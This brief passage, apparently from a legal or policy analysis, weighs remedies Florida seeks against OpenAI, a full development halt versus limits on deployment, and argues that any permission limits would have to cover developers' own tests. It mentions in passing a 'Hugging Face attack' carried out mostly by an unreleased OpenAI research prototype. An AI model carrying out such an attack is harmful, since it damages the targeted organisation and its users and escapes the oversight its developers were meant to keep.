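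Florida has asked for a very broad limit, which would stop OpenAI from developing its technology. A halt would prevent harm from future models, but it would do nothing about the agent that the retailer already uses, and it would block useful models that pose little danger. Limiting only what companies may sell or deploy would be too narrow, however, because the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased OpenAI research prototype. Limits on permissions would therefore have to cover developers' own tests.
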